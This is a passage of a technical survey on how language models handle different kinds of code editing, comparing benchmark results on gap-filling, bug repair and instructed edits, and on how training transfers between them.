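| Move to another language or platform | The program crashes after an upgrade to Python | The cursor is inside a check for older versions of Python | "Translate this function into Java." Benchmark: CodeEditorBench (translating) | The developer replaces one outdated call, and the editor offers to replace the next |

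The first row shows the same repair of `last_n` in four settings. Only the failing test shows that the old behaviour is wrong. HumanEvalFix covers only the first setting, and Cassano and colleagues criticise it for giving the same instruction with every problem.

The columns for gaps and recent edits list no benchmarks because researchers have tested both settings extensively but haven't sorted the results by purpose. The HumanEval infilling tests and SAFIM remove code from finished programs, so there is no fault or new requirement to classify. Next-edit benchmarks use real changes, which someone could label by purpose. Without such labels, a score for next-edit prediction can't show whether a model is better at applying a bug fix elsewhere in the code or at finishing a renaming.

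Purpose and input aren't fully independent, because a failure makes almost any edit look like a bug fix. *Organizational Designs for Software Maintenance* (Swanson, 1984) counts poor performance as a failure that corrective work addresses, so the speed test could belong in the first row. The ISO/IEC/IEEE draft likewise allows adaptive work to begin as a correction if the environment has already changed, for example when an upgrade causes a crash.

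### What each sorting is good for

An evaluator needs to know an edit's purpose to choose the right check. For a bug fix, the old code should fail a test that the new code passes. For restructuring or polishing, both versions should pass the same tests, so the evaluator needs another measure, such as speed or readability. Knowing the purpose also helps a team compare a benchmark with its own work. For example, a company that mostly moves old programs to new platforms would learn little from CanItEdit.

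Sorting by input is more useful for building an assistant, because the input determines what the model has to infer and what training data it needs. It is also easier to apply consistently. Anyone can check whether a prompt contains a test or a request, but two groups of researchers disagreed about how many of the same 108 EDIT-Bench problems were bug fixes, counting about 24 and 39.

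## Does skill at one kind of editing carry over to the others?

There is only patchy evidence that training a model for one kind of editing improves it at the other three, as we would expect if all four relied on a single ability. Models seem to learn most of what they need in their original training, and later training for one kind of editing can leave the model no better at the others or make it worse at them. Much of the decline comes from how the model presents its answer, and its knowledge of code may be intact.

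Suppose that a model that follows written requests well receives `last_n` with a gap above the `return` line, and its answer fails the test. There are three likely explanations:

- **Missing ability.** The model doesn't work out that n = 0 needs a guard.
- **Unfamiliar format.** It could write the guard if someone asked for it in words, but it has had little practice with the markers around the gap.
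- **Lack of restraint.** It writes the guard and then keeps going, perhaps with an explanation in English that Python can't run.

A model may fail an editing task because it lacks the ability, because the format is unfamiliar, or because it writes more than the task requires, and all three produce the same score. Presenting the task in another format tests for the second cause, and removing the extra text from the output tests for the third. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the ability.

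### What instruction tuning does to gap-filling

Many developers release a code model in a base version and an instruct version, which is trained further on requests and answers. In *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions of seven open models and called the loss they found the "instruction-tuning tax".

Both versions received gaps in the usual format, with markers. For completion, they received the start of a function with a docstring and wrote the rest, so the docstring worked much like a written request. These are the pass@1 scores on SAFIM, the benchmark of syntactic gaps, and on BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve many library functions:

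| Model | SAFIM gaps, base | SAFIM gaps, instruct | Completion, base | Completion, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 39.6% | 40.2% | 26.2% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 48.0% | 46.4% | 39.7% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 62.9% | 55.3% | 51.8% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 69.7% | 57.4% | 54.6% | 59.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 47.5% | 26.8% | 27.2% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 60.3% | 23.6% | 38.5% | 41.1% |
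| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 64.3% | 11.0% | 47.0% | 49.4% |

Instruct models did better at completion, although the DeepSeek gains are small enough to be due to chance. All the instruct models except the smallest Qwen model did worse at filling gaps, and the loss grew with model size in both families.

The instruct version of the largest DeepSeek model scored 53 points lower than the base version on SAFIM, but it can still fill gaps in code. When a single line was missing from a hand-written Python class, it reproduced the original line 79.5% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the base version.

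The results on the HumanEval infilling tests are harder to use because they conflict. The instruct versions of the two smaller DeepSeek models lose 21 and 38 points in the main scores, but they solve more problems in a problem-by-problem comparison in the same paper.

To find out what had gone wrong, Chang and colleagues sorted samples of 50 failed answers from each version of two models. Combining their shares with the scores above gives a rough breakdown for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on SAFIM:

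| Share of all SAFIM tasks | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 60% | 24% |
| Failed, with extra or redundant code | 4% | 44% |
| Failed because the code did the wrong thing | 36% | 32% |

The answers with extra code account for the whole loss. With samples of 50, the 44% could be off by about ten points, and some of the answers with extra code may also have contained faulty logic. Even so, wrong code doesn't seem to have become more common. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B shows a similar pattern on the HumanEval infilling tests, where failures with extra code rose from about 3% of the tasks to 18%.

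A model may add extra code because it tends to write more than is needed, or because its training included little of the format. If the instruction data contained no fill-in-the-middle examples, training on it may have made the model less likely to write the end marker.

Tuning a model on requests and answers doesn't have to cause a loss as large as DeepSeek's. Chang and colleagues also tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model themselves, first on 75,000 public examples of requests and answers and then on another 110,000. Its scores on the three gap-filling tests fell by only 1 to 3 points. The SAFIM score varied between 37% and 51% during the second stage, so its final drop of 3 points is weak evidence of a real loss.

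The same training had opposite effects on two completion tests. The score for completing methods in hand-written classes rose from 35.9% to 59.3%, while the BigCodeBench score fell from 39.7% to 27.9%. Completion may therefore itself involve more than one skill.

After 3,750 examples, the tuned model solved 81.7% of HumanEval, the same as after all 185,000. The examples probably taught it how to answer a request, since so few could hardly have taught it to program.

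### When another prompt brings the skill back

An unfamiliar prompt format can make a model seem worse at fixing bugs than it is. StarCoder2-15B, an open base model from 2024, repaired 9.7% of the Python bugs in HumanEvalFix when given an ordinary instruction to fix them. With no extra training, it repaired 48.6% when its developers presented the same bugs as a GitHub discussion, in which one user posts the faulty function and another replies with the fix. The model had seen many GitHub discussions in this layout during its original training.

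Across six programming languages, the average rose from 22.0% to 38.7%. Only the C++ results got worse, mainly because a third of the answers broke off partway through.

In the discussion format, StarCoder2-15B also solved 43.1% of CanItEdit's problems with descriptive instructions and 38.5% with lazy ones. Its predecessor, StarCoderBase-15B, scored 38.2% and 26.4% with a prompt that imitates a commit.

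StarCoder2-15B, however, was worse than its predecessor at filling gaps, reproducing only 48.4% of missing Python lines compared with 62% for StarCoderBase-15B. A programming error had reduced the share of fill-in-the-middle examples for most of its training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that a model can improve at following edit instructions while getting worse at filling gaps.

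The format of edits also matters in training. In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026), training on ordinary diffs lowered a model's HumanEval score from 54.1% to 47.6%, while training on search-and-replace edits raised it to 59.8%. The paper attributes the drop to the diffs' fragile line numbers and unverified context. Only the search-and-replace edits had been verified, so cleaner data may explain part of the difference.

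### Does learning to write code improve editing?

Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *SelfCodeAlign*, had a base model, CodeQwen1.5-7B, invent programming exercises, answer them and write tests for its own answers. They then trained it on 74,000 answers that passed. The exercises asked for new functions, classes and programs, which makes CanItEdit a test of whether skill at writing code carries over to editing it:

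| Version of CodeQwen1.5-7B | HumanEval+ (writing functions) | CanItEdit (both kinds of instruction) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 45.7% | 38.4% |
| Trained on OctoPack's data | 50.6% | 36.5% |
| Trained with SelfCodeAlign | 67.1% | 39.0% |
| Official chat version | 77.7% | 39.9% |

Training with SelfCodeAlign raised the base model's score by 21 points in writing functions but by only 0.6 in editing, from 38.4% to 39.0%. The editing gain amounts to about one more of the 210 combinations of problem and instruction. Scores rose by 2 to 3 points for fixing errors and improving features, and fell by 3 points for new requirements. Wei and colleagues call 39.0% a strong result for a model with no special training in editing, and it beat several instruct models of similar size, but the base model had scored nearly as well.

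OctoPack's data includes commits, but training on it lowered the editing score by about 2 points. EditCoder, by contrast, gained a great deal from training on commits. EditCoder's base model started from a lower score, so it may have had more to learn about the format of an edit request. The two sets of commits were also filtered differently.

IBM's Granite models, also from 2024, are a weaker test of transfer because their instruction data included commits. They are useful for a different comparison, since IBM tested several sizes on three kinds of editing. The gap-filling scores are for the base models, and the others are for the instruct models:

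| Size (parameters) | Missing lines reproduced exactly | Bugs fixed (HumanEvalFix) | CanItEdit, descriptive instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 76.6% | 40.4% | 39.7% |
| 20 billion | 76.1% | 41.1% | 40.5% |
| 34 billion | 76.0% | 50.2% | 50.3% |

Bug fixing and instructed editing improved together, but gap-filling didn't improve. The bug-fixing benchmark, HumanEvalFix, also includes a written instruction, so the first two tasks are very similar for the model. Gap-filling scores may have stayed flat partly because they were measured by exact match.

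### Repairing a bug by filling a gap

Software can also turn one kind of editing into another. AlphaRepair, a system from 2022, was an early example of repair by infilling, which works roughly like this:

1. The software finds the line that is probably faulty.
2. It deletes the line and marks the gap.
3. A model fills the gap several times.
4. The software runs the tests and keeps a version that passes.

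A model with no training in repair can fix a bug by filling the gap left when the faulty code is deleted. Deleting the fault also prevents the model from copying it, which models often did on HumanEvalFix. For example, one HumanEvalFix function should report whether two numbers are closer together than a threshold, but it leaves out `abs`. With the faulty calculation deleted, the surrounding code still shows that the function compares a distance with a threshold, so a model filling the gap has a good chance of including `abs`.

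In `last_n`, hiding the fault makes the repair harder. Once the software deletes `return items[-n:]`, only the function's first line is left. The most natural completion is the same faulty line, because Python programmers usually get the last n elements that way. Unless someone adds the failing test to the prompt, nothing in it shows that the line fails when n = 0.

Deleting a faulty line can also remove correct information that appears nowhere else, such as the name of a setting or an unusual constant, so the model has to guess what it could have copied. If the bug is a missing statement, there is no faulty line to delete, so the software has to choose where to insert a gap.

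GrACE avoids much of this loss, because its prompt lets the model fill a gap while still seeing the code it is replacing.

### Filling gaps as practice for writing programs

Bavarian and colleagues found that models that learned to fill gaps were still about as good at ordinary code generation as before. In *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) used gap-filling to improve ordinary code generation.

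They worked with preference training, in which a model sees a good and a bad answer to the same problem and learns to make the good one relatively more likely. In code, the two answers are often almost identical. One of their examples has two 17-line programs that differ only in line 16, where the bad one calculates an area incorrectly. Ordinary preference training also penalises line 17 of the bad program, even though that line is correct.

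Ren and colleagues restrict the lesson to the part that matters:

1. They take a correct solution and cut out a complete block, such as a loop, an `if` statement or a function.
2. The model fills the gap five times.
3. They run the problem's tests on each version.
4. They pair a filling that fails with the most similar one that passes.
5. They train the model only on the difference between the two fillings, starting with short blocks and moving on to longer ones.

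Half of the training examples use the gap format. The other half present the same filling as part of an ordinary chat answer, so that the model can still chat.

They used 5,000 programming problems to train three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder's instruct model. LiveCodeBench consists of recent competition problems:

| Size and test | Before | Ordinary preference training | Preference training with gaps |
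|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, HumanEval+ | 66.5% | 69.5% | 71.3% |
| 3 billion, HumanEval+ | 80.5% | 80.5% | 82.3% |
| 7 billion, HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 84.1% | 87.2% |
| 1.5 billion, LiveCodeBench | 6.7% | 7.8% | 10.8% |
| 3 billion, LiveCodeBench | 10.4% | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| 7 billion, LiveCodeBench | 16.8% | 17.5% | 18.3% |

The improvement could come entirely from the more precise feedback rather than from practice at filling gaps. Ren and colleagues tested variants of the method on the smallest model, which allows a rough check. The model's average across their eight test scores was 38.7% before training and 41.7% after ordinary preference training. Using the fillings only in chat answers, where the model can't see the code after the gap, gave 42.2%. Using them only in the gap format gave 43.2%, the same as mixing the two.

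Training on fill-in-the-middle completion seems to carry over to writing whole programs. The evidence is weak because the measured differences are about a point on one small model. All the tests measure code generation, so they can't show whether the model also got better at editing.

The method also needs a model that can still fill in missing code. Ren and colleagues warn that most models may struggle to do this after fine-tuning, which is consistent with the decline in this ability in DeepSeek's instruct models.

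### Training one model on several kinds of edit

In *Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits*, Aggarwal, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained the NextCoder family of models on edits made for many purposes. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B wrote about 127,000 training examples in eight programming languages. Each example contains a program with a deliberate weakness, such as a bug, slow code or a security hole, and an edit that corrects it. The instructions for these edits range from a casual sentence to a detailed plan or a conversation.

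Ordinary fine-tuning on these edits made the models worse at writing new code. Aggarwal and colleagues suspected that it changed too many of the model's weights. Their method, SeleKT, trains all the weights as usual but pauses at regular intervals to undo most of the changes:

θ ← θ_base + γ(θ − θ_base)

Here θ_base is a weight's original value and θ is its current one. γ is 1 for the small share of weights that have changed the most, which keep their current values, and 0 for the rest, which return to their original values. The method chooses the weights again each time, so the selection can change during training.

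Aggarwal and colleagues report that NextCoder kept its ability to write new code and that its 7-billion-parameter version beat models of similar size on five editing benchmarks. Learning to edit therefore doesn't have to damage code generation. But NextCoder's training covered several editing purposes with only one of the four kinds of input, since every example came with a written request and none included marked gaps or edit histories.

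Microsoft's current Copilot model combines different kinds of input and output. It replaces separate models for completion, nearby edits and distant edits, which the editor called in a fixed order. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* gives an example of how that order affected suggestions. A developer had typed `Fa` in a file about penguins. The old system called the completion model first, and because that model could only add text after the cursor, it suggested `FastingPenguin`. The combined model instead changed `Fa` to `Fish`, which Microsoft describes as a correction that suits the context.

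Microsoft first combined nearby and distant edits. In an A/B test against the three separate models, the combined model generated 59% fewer tokens and its suggestions appeared 6.8% sooner, with no statistically significant drop in the number of suggestions developers accepted or the amount of code they kept. Microsoft added completion in a second stage because completion accounts for more than 70% of edit opportunities and the harder editing tasks had to be addressed first.

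These tests show that one model can take over several kinds of editing without an obvious loss. They can't show whether training on one kind improved the others, because the combined model also had a new output format and new training data. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without each kind of edit and compare the results.

The ability to leave code alone seems to carry over especially poorly. A written request always calls for a change, so a model trained on requests gets little practice in making none. Claude Sonnet 4 led the EDIT-Bench leaderboard, yet when Chen and colleagues tested Claude 4 at Ant Group, it rarely left code unchanged when it should have. GitHub's first next-edit model, trained on pull requests, suggested too few edits. In both cases, the model's earlier training had given it little evidence of when a developer wants an edit.
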